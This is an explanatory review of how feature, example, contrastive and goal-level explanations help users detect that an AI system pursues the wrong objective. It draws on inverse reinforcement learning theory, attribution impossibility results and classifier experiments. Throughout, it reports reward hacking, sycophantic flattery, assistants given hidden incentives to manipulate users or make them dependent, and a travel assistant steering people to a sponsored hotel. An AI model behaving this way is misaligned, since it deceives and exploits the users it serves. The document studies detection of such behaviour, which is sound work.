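# Which explanations help users detect that an AI system is pursuing the wrong objective

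## What it means to notice that an AI system has the wrong objective

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has the wrong objective when its choices serve something other than what its user wants or would endorse. A video feed may keep people watching so long that they lose sleep. A chat assistant may praise a business plan that deserves criticism, or recommend a hotel because a sponsor wants to fill its rooms. A system can have the wrong objective without malfunctioning, since it may be very good at a task its user never set.

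Users rarely see an AI system's objective directly. They see its output, such as a row of videos or a paragraph of advice, sometimes with an explanation, such as a note that a video was recommended "because you watched" another. Designers usually add explanations to make a system easier to understand and trust. Whether an explanation also helps users notice that the system has the wrong objective depends on the kind of explanation, who supplies it and what researchers count as noticing.

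### Objectives, proxies and mistakes

A system's objective is whatever its choices tend to maximize in practice, which may not match how the company describes the product. The objective can come from a reward function (a formula that scores behaviour during training), a business metric, people's feedback or written instructions.

Much of what people want from software is hard to measure, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. YouTube's blog describes several that its recommender has used. Early on, the system treated a click as a sign of satisfaction. By 2011 the company had learned that people click on a misleading thumbnail and then leave, so in 2012 it added watch time, and views immediately fell by 20%. Watch time was also flawed, since people stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars,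 and it counts only time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". Most viewings produce no rating, so a model predicts the missing ones. The system now relies largely on predicted survey answers, which are closer to satisfaction than clicks are but are still a proxy.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes reward hacking as behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true one, and cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that it is almost always possible. Unless the two rewards rank all behaviours the same way or one of them is constant, some change in behaviour will raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), most experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions.

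A wrong objective differs from a mistake made in pursuit of the right one. The standard illustration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which describes a game-playing agent that learned to reach a coin in a fixed position. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but went to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) turns this into a test. A system has the wrong goal if it has the abilities needed to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead of the intended one. If the system lacks those abilities, the failure is one of competence.

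Incompetence and a wrong objective also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world makes an incompetent planner more reliable, but makes a planner with a biased reward better at reaching the wrong goal. A user who mistakes a sponsored recommendation for a clumsy one may wait for the next version to fix it, though that version may only be more persuasive.

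How could anyone tell the two apart from outside? Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same question to a model many times, usually 30 or more, and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model has high bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, and high variance if its answers scatter. The paper treats bias as the mark of a consistently pursued wrong objective, and reports that variance made up a growing share of the error as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Many of the failures people see in long tasks are therefore probably noise. Bias alone doesn't show that a model has the wrong objective, since a model with a false belief about a country's capital will also repeat its error. A run of errors that all favour the same end, such as one brand or a longer session, does point to an objective, but a single conversation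 seldom contains enough choices to reveal that pattern.

### Where a wrong objective comes from

Sometimes an AI system's provider chooses its objective. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives the example of a system that advises on pneumonia from X-rays. Whoever trains it must decide what counts as good advice, and that decision may reflect the preferences of the doctors who use the system, the hospital that buys it or the software company that makes it. For social media, the objective usually suggested is engagement, meaning the time and activity people give to a service.

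Engagement was at issue in a 2026 Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram and YouTube had addicted and harmed minors. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026 (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026). *Mark Zuckerberg takes the stand in landmark trial over social media addiction* (Najib, Schulze and colleagues, 2026) describes an email from Zuckerberg, chief executive of Instagram's owner, Meta, about raising time spent by 12% over three years. Zuckerberg testified that the company once had such goals but had replaced them with "utility and value", and he called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable. The lawyer replied that people also do more of what they are addicted to. The jury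 found against the companies, and both have appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The two sides in that exchange disagreed about what watch time indicates, though both could accept the same number of minutes. A user who learns only that a feed predicts watch time still can't resolve that disagreement.

Training can also produce a wrong objective that nobody chose. The best-known case is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Developers of chat assistants commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This uses people's approval as a proxy for good answers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and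 Sultana, 2026) summarizes earlier research in which models trained this way put agreement first because it earned reward. Some of the Reddit users in the study instead thought the company had deliberately designed the assistant to end its replies with offers of more help, to raise engagement. Because the behaviour looks much the same under either explanation, a user may correctly recognize that an assistant aims to please but be wrong about who or what made it do so.

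The third origin is instruction. Companies that build on a language model usually give it written directions that the user does not see, and those directions can favour a sponsor. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people to discuss everyday questions with a model. In some conditions, the model had directions to serve a hidden incentive, an objective that benefits someone other than the user and that the user does not know about. The harmful incentives included making people dependent on the assistant, extracting private data and selling things. An assistant meant to make people dependent might tell someone who feels alone that it is the only one they can turn to. Other assistants in the study had hidden aims that were meant to help people, so concealment alone does not make an objective wrong.

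An AI system can also end up with the wrong objective because a user's instructions are incomplete. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* treats a prompt as a proxy for what the user has in mind, because the prompt leaves out some requirements and the options the user has already rejected. A coding agent that follows a request to the letter but defeats its purpose has the wrong objective, even though no sponsor supplied it.

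### Kinds of explanation, and who supplies them

A video feed is a convenient place to see the main kinds side by side.

A feature explanation, such as "Because you watched a tennis match," tells the user which parts of the input most influenced an output. YouTube gives a general version on its help pages, where it explains that the homepage relies mainly on a person's watch history, while the choice of the next video relies mainly on the current one. For an image classifier, the equivalent is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the output.

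An example-based explanation shows similar cases, past behaviour or influential training data. A YouTube page for video creators gives a simple one, "viewers of video A also watched video B". A log of the last fifty videos a feed recommended after midnight would be more revealing.

A contrastive explanation compares the system's choice with an alternative and gives the gains and losses of each. An invented example is "We placed this clip above a language lesson. We expect you to watch the clip for eleven minutes and rate it two stars, and to watch the lesson for six minutes and rate it five." The user can see that expected viewing time outweighed expected rating.

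A goal-level explanation states what the system optimizes for. The same page for creators has one under the heading "The algorithm has two goals," which are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximize long-term viewer satisfaction. When the explanation comes from the system or its provider, it is a goal disclosure. A goal disclosure answers the user's question most directly and is the easiest explanation to write without changing the product.

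The source of an explanation matters because sources differ in what they know and what they stand to gain. A chat assistant can describe itself, but its account may not be faithful, meaning that it may not report what really produced the behaviour. The provider knows its metrics but has a commercial reason to describe them favourably. Third parties include auditors, courts and independent software such as AI Watchdog, a cartoon dog that sits beside a chat window and barks at signs of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) kept the tool separate from the assistant so that it would not share the chatbot provider's incentives. As a result, it reads only the text of the conversation and has to infer everything else. A court can show a jury internal targets, but years after the fact.

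### Noticing, naming, trusting and resisting

Studies of explanations measure several different things under the heading of "detection".

Noticing, the weakest form of detection, means judging that something is off, perhaps by flagging a message, without saying what. Naming the objective is harder. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), the European Commission described how the feed shows more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness or body image, and how this can harm people. It noticed a problem and gave evidence, but did not say whether the feed maximizes minutes watched, predicted ratings or advertising income, any of which would produce the same pattern.

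Users may also name an objective only partly. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), which tests whether models will reveal hidden objectives under questioning, breaks each objective into three details. For a flight-booking assistant, the details are that it favours a particular airline, that the airline is American Airlines, and that the favoured flights are a worse deal. The same scoring would suit human users. Someone who says "it is pushing an airline on me" has identified one of the three details, which may be enough to protect them.

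Lower trust is a change in attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. It is useful only if it is selective, because a user who distrusts every assistant after reading a warning has not learned to tell a sponsored assistant from an honest one.

Resistance describes what users do, whether or not they detect the wrong objective. In the AI Watchdog experiment, a travel assistant described one Paris hotel warmly in two or three sentences and a nearby alternative in one flat sentence, although the favoured hotel cost more and had lower ratings. The experiment counted participants who chose the favoured hotel as having complied. But a participant could choose the other hotel to save money without suspecting the assistant, or recognise the sales talk and book the favoured hotel anyway. Experiments do find that detection and resistance do not always occur together, so a result for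 one is weak evidence about the other.

Satisfaction with an explanation is easy to measure, but it doesn't show that a user has noticed a wrong objective. "Because you watched a tennis match" may be true, clear and welcome whether the feed is built to benefit viewers or to keep them up all night. A pleasing explanation can raise trust in a system that deserves less of it, while one that exposes a sponsor may leave the user annoyed with the explanation itself. Research on protective tools has also focused on approval. In their review of earlier work, Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that studies of browser extensions for spotting manipulative web design emphasized perceived usefulness, and that the study of another tool, Dark Pita, explicitly did not assess whether it changed behaviour.

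### Hits and false alarms

A user who suspected every system would catch every wrong objective, so the number of hits means little without the number of false alarms, where someone judges a sound system to have a wrong objective. How much false alarms matter depends on how common wrong objectives are.

In an example with invented numbers, an assistant has the wrong objective in 100 of 1,000 sessions, and a warning correctly flags 35% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900.

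| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Right objective | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 80 warnings are right, or about 44%, even though the warning is seven times as likely to fire in a bad session as in a good one. Silence is not very reassuring either: 65 of the 920 quiet sessions, about 7%, have a wrong objective, against 10% overall. In general, with hit rate h, false-alarm rate f and a share b of sessions that have a wrong objective, the proportion of warnings that are right is

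h × b ÷ (h × b + f × (1 − b))

If an experimenter plants the wrong objective in half of the sessions, the same warning is right 87.5% of the time. Laboratory results can therefore make a warning look reliable even if it would usually be wrong in ordinary use.

In the AI Watchdog study, each participant who could dismiss the warnings read 28 messages from the assistant, including 10 that the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. On average, the classifier behind the warnings missed 1.3 of those 10 and raised 4.1 alerts on the other 18, so about two thirds of its alerts matched the script. If only one message in ten were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about 30% of the alerts would be right. The script is an imperfect standard, however, because human coders who checked a sample found manipulation in 88% of the messages scripted as manipulative and 2% of the neutral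 ones. A few of the apparent false alarms were therefore probably correct.

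## What an explanation can reveal about an objective in theory

Even after a user has watched a feed for a long time, many different objectives could still account for its choices. This follows from the mathematics of inferring objectives from behaviour, which computer scientists have studied since the late 1990s, usually with a machine watching a person. The same mathematics applies when a person watches a machine, and it indicates what information an explanation would have to add.

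### Why behaviour leaves the objective open

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy, a rule for picking an action in every situation, that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal and found that there are many. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) point out in *Value Alignment Verification* that a reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because it makes no action better than any other. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from inferior ones. A computer can find that function efficiently, but the behaviour doesn't show that it is the true one.

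Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption, since people make systematic mistakes, and the problem became much worse. Their basic result needs five symbols. S is the set of situations an agent can face, and A is the set of actions it can take. A reward function R gives every pair of a situation and an action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π assigns an action from A to every situation in S. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so p(R) is what an agent with planner p does when its reward function is R. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and blunders. The theorem is:

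For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

Any reward function is compatible with an agent's policy π, because the agent's planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward. An observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation therefore still can't rule out any reward function without assuming something about the planner.

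A feed that keeps people up until two in the morning may be good at maximizing minutes watched, or very bad at helping people get to bed on time. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether a system has the wrong objective or is pursuing the right one badly. The test in *Goal Misgeneralization* addresses this problem by first checking the system's abilities, which are part of the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account of an agent's behaviour doesn't help to identify its reward function. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward function. Some of the simplest accounts are useless, such as one that combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores its reward function. Any account also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the agent has the opposite reward function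 and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it is given. They also claim that a sensible account of a human being is more complex than the useless ones, but they argue for this rather than prove it. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which rewards are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Someone trying to infer a commercial feed's objective from its behavior has a better starting point than someone trying to infer a person's, because they can reasonably assume that the feed is good at maximizing something. Companies tune recommenders against metrics, as YouTube did with clicks and then watch time.

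How much remains open after that assumption? Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, sorted reward functions into groups whose members produce exactly the same data. Even unlimited data can identify only the group. If the data consist of optimal behaviour, a group contains all the reward functions that make the same actions best in every situation. One way to move around within a group is to pay a bonus for entering a situation and charge for leaving it:

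R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′, and R′ is the altered reward. Φ assigns each situation an arbitrary number, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts the next step's reward. The bonuses and penalties cancel from one step to the next, so the best actions stay the same.

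This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of the same system in the same environment, but it matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that two reward functions can agree about all behaviour in one environment and differ without limit in another where the same action has different consequences. The result requires rewards that depend on the situation an action leads to. Data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann stress that no number of environments removes the kind that comes from an unknown planner.

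Occasional inconsistency in a system's choices can help an observer learn its objective. If the system picks the worse of two options more often when their values are close, the observer can infer from its error rate how close they are, whereas perfectly consistent choices would show only which option it values more.

### Two screens

An invented example shows how an explanation can narrow down a system's possible objectives. A feed must choose between two cooking videos for a user who often watches cooking. For each video, it predicts how many minutes the user will watch and the satisfaction rating out of 10 that the user will later give. Its objective is to maximize either minutes watched or satisfaction.

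| Screen | Video | Predicted minutes | Predicted satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | 12 | 8 |
| One | B | 10 | 7 |
| Two | C | 15 | 3 |
| Two | D | 9 | 8 |

On screen one, a feed that maximizes minutes and a feed that maximizes satisfaction both show A. On screen two, the feed that maximizes minutes shows C, while the one that maximizes satisfaction shows D.

The same is true of mixed objectives. Suppose the feed scores each video as m × minutes + k × satisfaction, where m and k are non-negative weights, not both zero. A beats B by 2m + k, which is positive whatever the weights, so the choice of A reveals nothing about them. C beats D by 6m − 5k, so if the feed shows C, a point of satisfaction is worth less than 1.2 minutes in its score. If a third screen showed the feed choosing a video with one more minute and four fewer points than the alternative, a point would be worth less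 than 15 seconds. Brown and colleagues use the same geometry for rewards that are weighted sums, where each observed choice rules out part of the space of possible weights.

Suppose the feed maximizes minutes, so it shows A on screen one and C on screen two. The four kinds of explanation would give the user the following evidence.

| Explanation | Screen one: feed shows A | Screen two: feed shows C |
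|---|---|---|
| Feature: "because you watch cooking" | Fits both objectives | Fits both objectives |
| Example: similar past choices, with users' later ratings | Long, well-rated videos, which fit both | Long, badly rated videos, which suggest minutes |
| Contrastive: the predictions for both videos | A leads on both measures, so it fits both | C gains six minutes and loses five points, which points to minutes |
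| Goal-level: "we aim for your satisfaction" | Agrees with the choice, as "we aim for minutes" would | Conflicts with the choice, if the user can see the predictions |

The feature explanation fails because an interest in cooking raises both predictions. An explanation that cited a different feature, such as "Because we expect you to watch for 12 minutes", would do better. If faithful, it would point to minutes watched as the objective, even on screen one. The goal-level explanation provides no information by itself if a provider with something to hide would give the same explanation as an honest one.

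The contrastive explanation on screen two also addresses the problem of the unknown planner. A user who saw only that the feed had picked C might suspect a mistake, since a feed that optimizes for satisfaction could have wrongly predicted a rating of nine. The explanation rules this out by showing that the feed picked C despite predicting a rating of three.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the same contrast in driving. A self-driving car alone on a highway keeps to its lane at the speed limit, however it weighs safety against speed. When it has to merge near another car, it must either cut in or brake, and its choice reveals its priorities. The paper uses this contrast to develop a method for choosing examples. An observer starts with a probability for each possible set of weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the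 car drive. The program then searches for the traffic situations that most increase the observer's probability for the true weights.

A perfect reasoner would discard any set of weights under which the observed route was even slightly worse than the best one. Huang and colleagues assumed that people are less exact and keep considering a set of weights if its best route looks much like the one they saw. To inform such people, a case needs a visible difference as well as a logical one. Screen two has a visible difference of five points of satisfaction.

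### The limits of feature attribution

Feature explanations often come from an attribution method, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether these numbers let a user infer how the output would change if an input changed. For example, a user who suspects a hotel assistant of favouring a sponsor would want to know whether the sponsor's hotel would drop down the list if it paid a smaller fee.

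The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the contributions it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output in a given case and its average output over a set of reference cases, known as the baseline. A method is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input gets the contribution it would have had alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

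The theorem also assumes two things. First, the input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition.

Under these assumptions, for any two ways an output might respond to an input, such as rising with the fee or ignoring it, the family contains two models that differ in exactly this way but have the same attribution for the fee. A user who relies on the attribution is therefore not guaranteed a hit rate above the worst-case false-alarm rate, so the attribution guarantees no more than a coin toss would.

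For example, suppose a model scores hotels only on the fee they pay. A hotel that pays 10 euros gets a score of 0.6, which is also the average score over the baseline. Under completeness, the fee's contribution must then be zero. But near 10 euros, the score could be flat or could rise steeply with each extra euro. The user wants to know how the score changes there, but the attribution depends on scores at baseline fees far from 10 euros.

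This worst-case result rules out a guarantee across the whole family of models, but some attributions will still be right, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For a simple family of curves with one input, they proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for between 25% and 50% of models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only points near the case being explained sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

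A few situations escape the theorem. If the model is linear, the usual attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the current input, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Repeated querying also works: change the input many times and see what the model does. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, testing n random changes never raises a false alarm and has a guaranteed hit rate of

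1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range of the changes and ε is the smallest effect worth finding. The cost is the problem. In one example with ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues needed about 20,000 queries for a hit rate above 90%, and the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs examined together. An auditor with automated access could do this. A person planning a weekend in Paris could at most ask again with a detail or two changed.

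*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, as minutes watched and videos finished might be, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally accurate models can rely on different correlated inputs, so a user could see "minutes watched" at the top one week and "videos finished" the next, after a retraining that left the feed's objective unchanged.

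### How much an explanation is worth

An explanation can fall short of these standards and still help someone make a better choice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring an explanation by how much better the best possible user could decide with it. Let s be the unknown fact, a the user's action, u(a, s) the payoff, and v the information the user sees, which is one possible value of a signal V. The best expected payoff with the signal is

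R(V) = E_v [ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

where E stands for an average weighted by probability. For each v, the ideal user updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, and the formula averages the results over all values of v. Without the signal, the best the user can do is R(∅) = maxₐ E(u(a, s)). The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅).

In the feed example, s is the feed's objective, and the user scores 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. If minutes and satisfaction are equally likely beforehand, R(∅) is 0.5. A contrastive explanation of screen one leaves the expected score at 0.5, so its value is zero. The same kind of explanation for screen two raises the expected score to 1, so its value is 0.5. The value also depends on what the user already believes. Someone who was already 90% sure that the feed maximized minutes would gain only 0.1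 from the explanation of screen two.

Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal user who already has a model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from them alone, because it contains no new information. On this account, such an explanation helps real people only because they don't extract all the information they already have. The proof does not cover explanations that draw on something hidden from the user, such as a feed's predictions or the weights in its score. Those explanations can inform even an ideal user, and objectives are usually hidden in this way.

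The framework separates the value of a task from the value of an explanation. The "theoretic value" is the most that an ideal user could gain from the full inputs, and it does not depend on which explanation is shown. The "independent value" is what that user could gain from the explanation alone. A third measure counts only the gain that people have not already achieved unaided. The "behavioural value" is the difference an explanation makes to real people's results.

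Guo and colleagues used these measures to re-analyse two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, they captured only about a fifth of the available gain. Heat maps of influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples raised it by 8. Highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the content of the explanations, perhaps closer reading. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained little that people had not already used, and Guo and colleagues argue that a pilot without explanations could have predicted the result.

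Both studies concern facts about a text, and neither asked people about a system's objective. A third demonstration, by Guo and colleagues, comes closer. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones, then had a language model playing the user judge which of the two had produced a given output. The explanations described the most active features in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns people can try to interpret. Three features held nearly all the useful information, but showing them raised accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five raised it by 4. Because the user was a language model, the results are weak evidence about people, but they do show that a reader can miss the answer even when the explanation contains it.

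### Where explanations should help most

If this theory is right, the choice of cases should matter more than the wording of the explanation. An experimenter could test this by giving two groups contrastive explanations in the same format. The first group's explanations would cover screens where the candidate objectives agree, and the second group's would cover screens where they disagree. The first group should name the objective no better than chance. If it did as well as the second, users must be getting their answer from something else, such as the tone of the explanation.

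Explaining a screen where the two objectives disagree is expected to help much more than explaining a random screen. Suppose the objectives disagree on one screen in ten and are equally likely beforehand. An ideal user who reads a contrastive explanation of one random screen identifies the system's objective correctly 55% of the time, and after ten random screens about 83% of the time. One explanation of a screen where the objectives disagree is enough for certainty, as long as the predictions are truthful and there are only two candidates.

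Work on testing robots supports the idea that a few well-chosen cases can reveal a lot about an objective. In a simple navigation task, Brown and colleagues needed only two comparisons between routes to check whether any robot that acts rationally on its reward function shared the tester's values. In simulated driving, one of their tests reached perfect accuracy with six of the original hundred questions. People may also benefit from careful selection. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a robot stated the most informative parts of its plan first, and people's predictions reached a hit ratio of 0.85 after a fifth of the plan. Researchers have run a more direct test with contrastive explanations, asking people to judge an agent's goal.

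Users should also benefit more from explanations when they know what they want. Brown and colleagues distinguish testers who can write down their reward function from testers who can only say which of two outcomes they prefer. Their best driving tests were 100% accurate when a simulated person with a fixed reward function supplied the preferences, but a test based on real people's preferences was 72% accurate. This is weak evidence for the claim, because the study with real people was a pilot and they may have answered inconsistently.

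A more precise experiment on feeds could ask users, before they see any explanation, how many minutes of viewing they would give up for a more satisfying video. Users would then look at screen two and say what the feed is maximizing and whether that is what they want. Clear preferences should make little difference to the first answer, because it depends on the predictions for C and D. They should improve the second, because a user without clear preferences can see that the feed gave up five points of satisfaction for six minutes of viewing and still not know whether they object to that trade.

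## Experiments with flawed classifiers: feature, concept and example explanations

Researchers have planted flaws in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, to test how well explanations expose faults. Because they know what is wrong with each classifier, they can check whether an explanation reveals the flaw and whether people notice it.

The planted flaw is usually a spurious signal, an irrelevant detail that correlates with the right answer in the training images. Classifiers also pick up such signals by accident. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) cites a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner used for each X-ray.

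A classifier like this closely resembles a system with the wrong objective. Its answers look right as long as the scanner correlates with fracture, but it fails systematically when that correlation no longer holds, like the game-playing agent that ran to the coin's usual place. In both cases, someone who checks only the outputs sees nothing wrong until conditions change.

The detector is only partly comparable to a system with the wrong objective. Its training rewarded correct diagnoses, but it learned a bad method for making them, whereas a feed tuned for minutes watched may be good at the wrong task. A heat map can also highlight a planted signal because the signal is part of the image, but no part of a video thumbnail corresponds to "minutes watched". Planted signals are therefore a lenient test of feature explanations, since people who miss a flaw that a heat map can highlight are unlikely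 to find an objective that it can't.

### Birds on blue sky

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier could tell empty sky from empty bamboo 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. Heat maps from all fifteen methods tested showed this reliance on backgrounds. They resembled maps of the background alone, with similarities of 0.78 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical.

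The team then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and heat maps from three of the methods, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. Across the three heat-map methods, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants said the maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the flawed classifier.

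Participants were firmer about a classifier trained on wrong labels, giving it medians of 1, 2 and 1, but they judged it mainly by its wrong breed names and largely ignored the maps. The researchers caution that this may reflect the task, since many people can recognise a beagle. Users of a system with the wrong objective often see no such obvious error.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

For the 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the person using the explanation doesn't know where to look, whereas in 2020 the researchers did know. They trained classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and in each case attached a signal to one category. The hand X-rays had to be sorted into five stages of development, and every pre-puberty image carried a hospital's initials, "MGH". For other classifiers, the signal was a pair of vertical stripes or a slight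 blur in the background, and the blur is much harder to see than the other signals.

To confirm that a classifier relied on its signal, the team took images that lacked the signal and that the classifier did not already place in the target category. They added the signal and counted how often the answer switched:

spurious score = P(classifier chooses the target category after the signal is added)

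A classifier that scored above 0.85 counted as flawed. One that scored below 0.1 for every signal and category counted as normal.

The team then compared heat maps in three ways, using an index of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The results for hand X-rays, across four heat-map methods, were:

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
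|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Flawed classifier's map of an image with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown signal | Flawed and normal classifiers' maps of an image without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Flawed and normal classifiers' maps of an image with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

A high score is good on the known-signal measure and bad on the other two. The maps marked the tag when it was present but hardly marked the blur. They also marked the tag for classifiers that ignored it. On dog photographs, the simplest method's maps matched the ideal map for a flawed classifier slightly better when the classifier was normal (0.76) than when it was flawed (0.71). A user who trusted those maps could not have told the two classifiers apart, which fits the proofs that attributions can't guarantee better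 results than random guessing.

The unknown-signal figures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that the maps don't reveal the flaw when the signal is absent, although most of the tag figures lie between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on their own scale. The flawed classifier's maps did look different from a normal classifier's, but someone checking a classifier usually has no normal classifier's maps to compare with.

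Guided Backpropagation, one of the four methods, had the best known-signal score for the tag and the worst scores on the other two measures. In the 2020 experiments, its maps barely changed when the researchers scrambled the upper layers of a network. This may explain the scores, because a method that produces much the same map regardless of what the network has learned will highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the network uses it.

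The paper also tested concept activation, which measures how strongly a category's score responds to a concept the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept, such as hospital tags, and a simple program finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates them from other images. The method then checks whether moving in that direction raises the score for "pre-puberty". It detected reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur, and it raised no false alarms about normal classifiers. When the team tested only medically sensible concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the results for flawed and normal classifiers looked alike.

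The third kind of explanation, training-point ranking, lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a tagged X-ray, a flawed classifier's list contained more tagged images. It also contained more images of the correct category. This is a common measure of a good list, so the flaw could make the classifier look more reliable.

### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly chose which participants to tell about possible spurious signals. Participants judged dog-breed classifiers with one of the three kinds of explanation or with predictions alone, using the same five-point scale as in 2020. The heat maps came from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly altered copies of an image. The median ratings were:

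| Explanation | Normal, not told | Flawed, not told | Normal, told | Flawed, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been told, every kind of explanation lowered the flawed classifier's median rating from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these differences as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and no group rejected the flawed classifier. Training-point ranking lowered the normal classifier's rating just as much, so it made people more doubtful of both classifiers but no better at telling them apart.

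Only people who knew about the signals and saw concept activation rated the flawed classifier 2, and according to the paper, this success was limited to visible signals. Knowing about the signals did not help people who saw only predictions, who rated the flawed classifier 4 and the normal one 3.

### Confirming a suspected flaw and discovering an unknown one

Many impressive demonstrations of explanations start with a flaw that somebody already suspects. In a well-known case, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow behind the wolves. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how significantly fewer people trusted that classifier after seeing an explanation that highlighted the bias. The experimenters already knew about the snow, so they could choose a picture that showed it.

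Users who don't already suspect the hospital tag must still choose the right inputs for each method. A heat map exposes the tag only if the user inspects a tagged image and asks about the category associated with the tag. Training-point ranking also needs a tagged test image. Concept activation requires a collection of tagged images, which users would have no reason to assemble unless they were already wondering about tags. Adebayo and colleagues also tried software that cuts images into segments and proposes them as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

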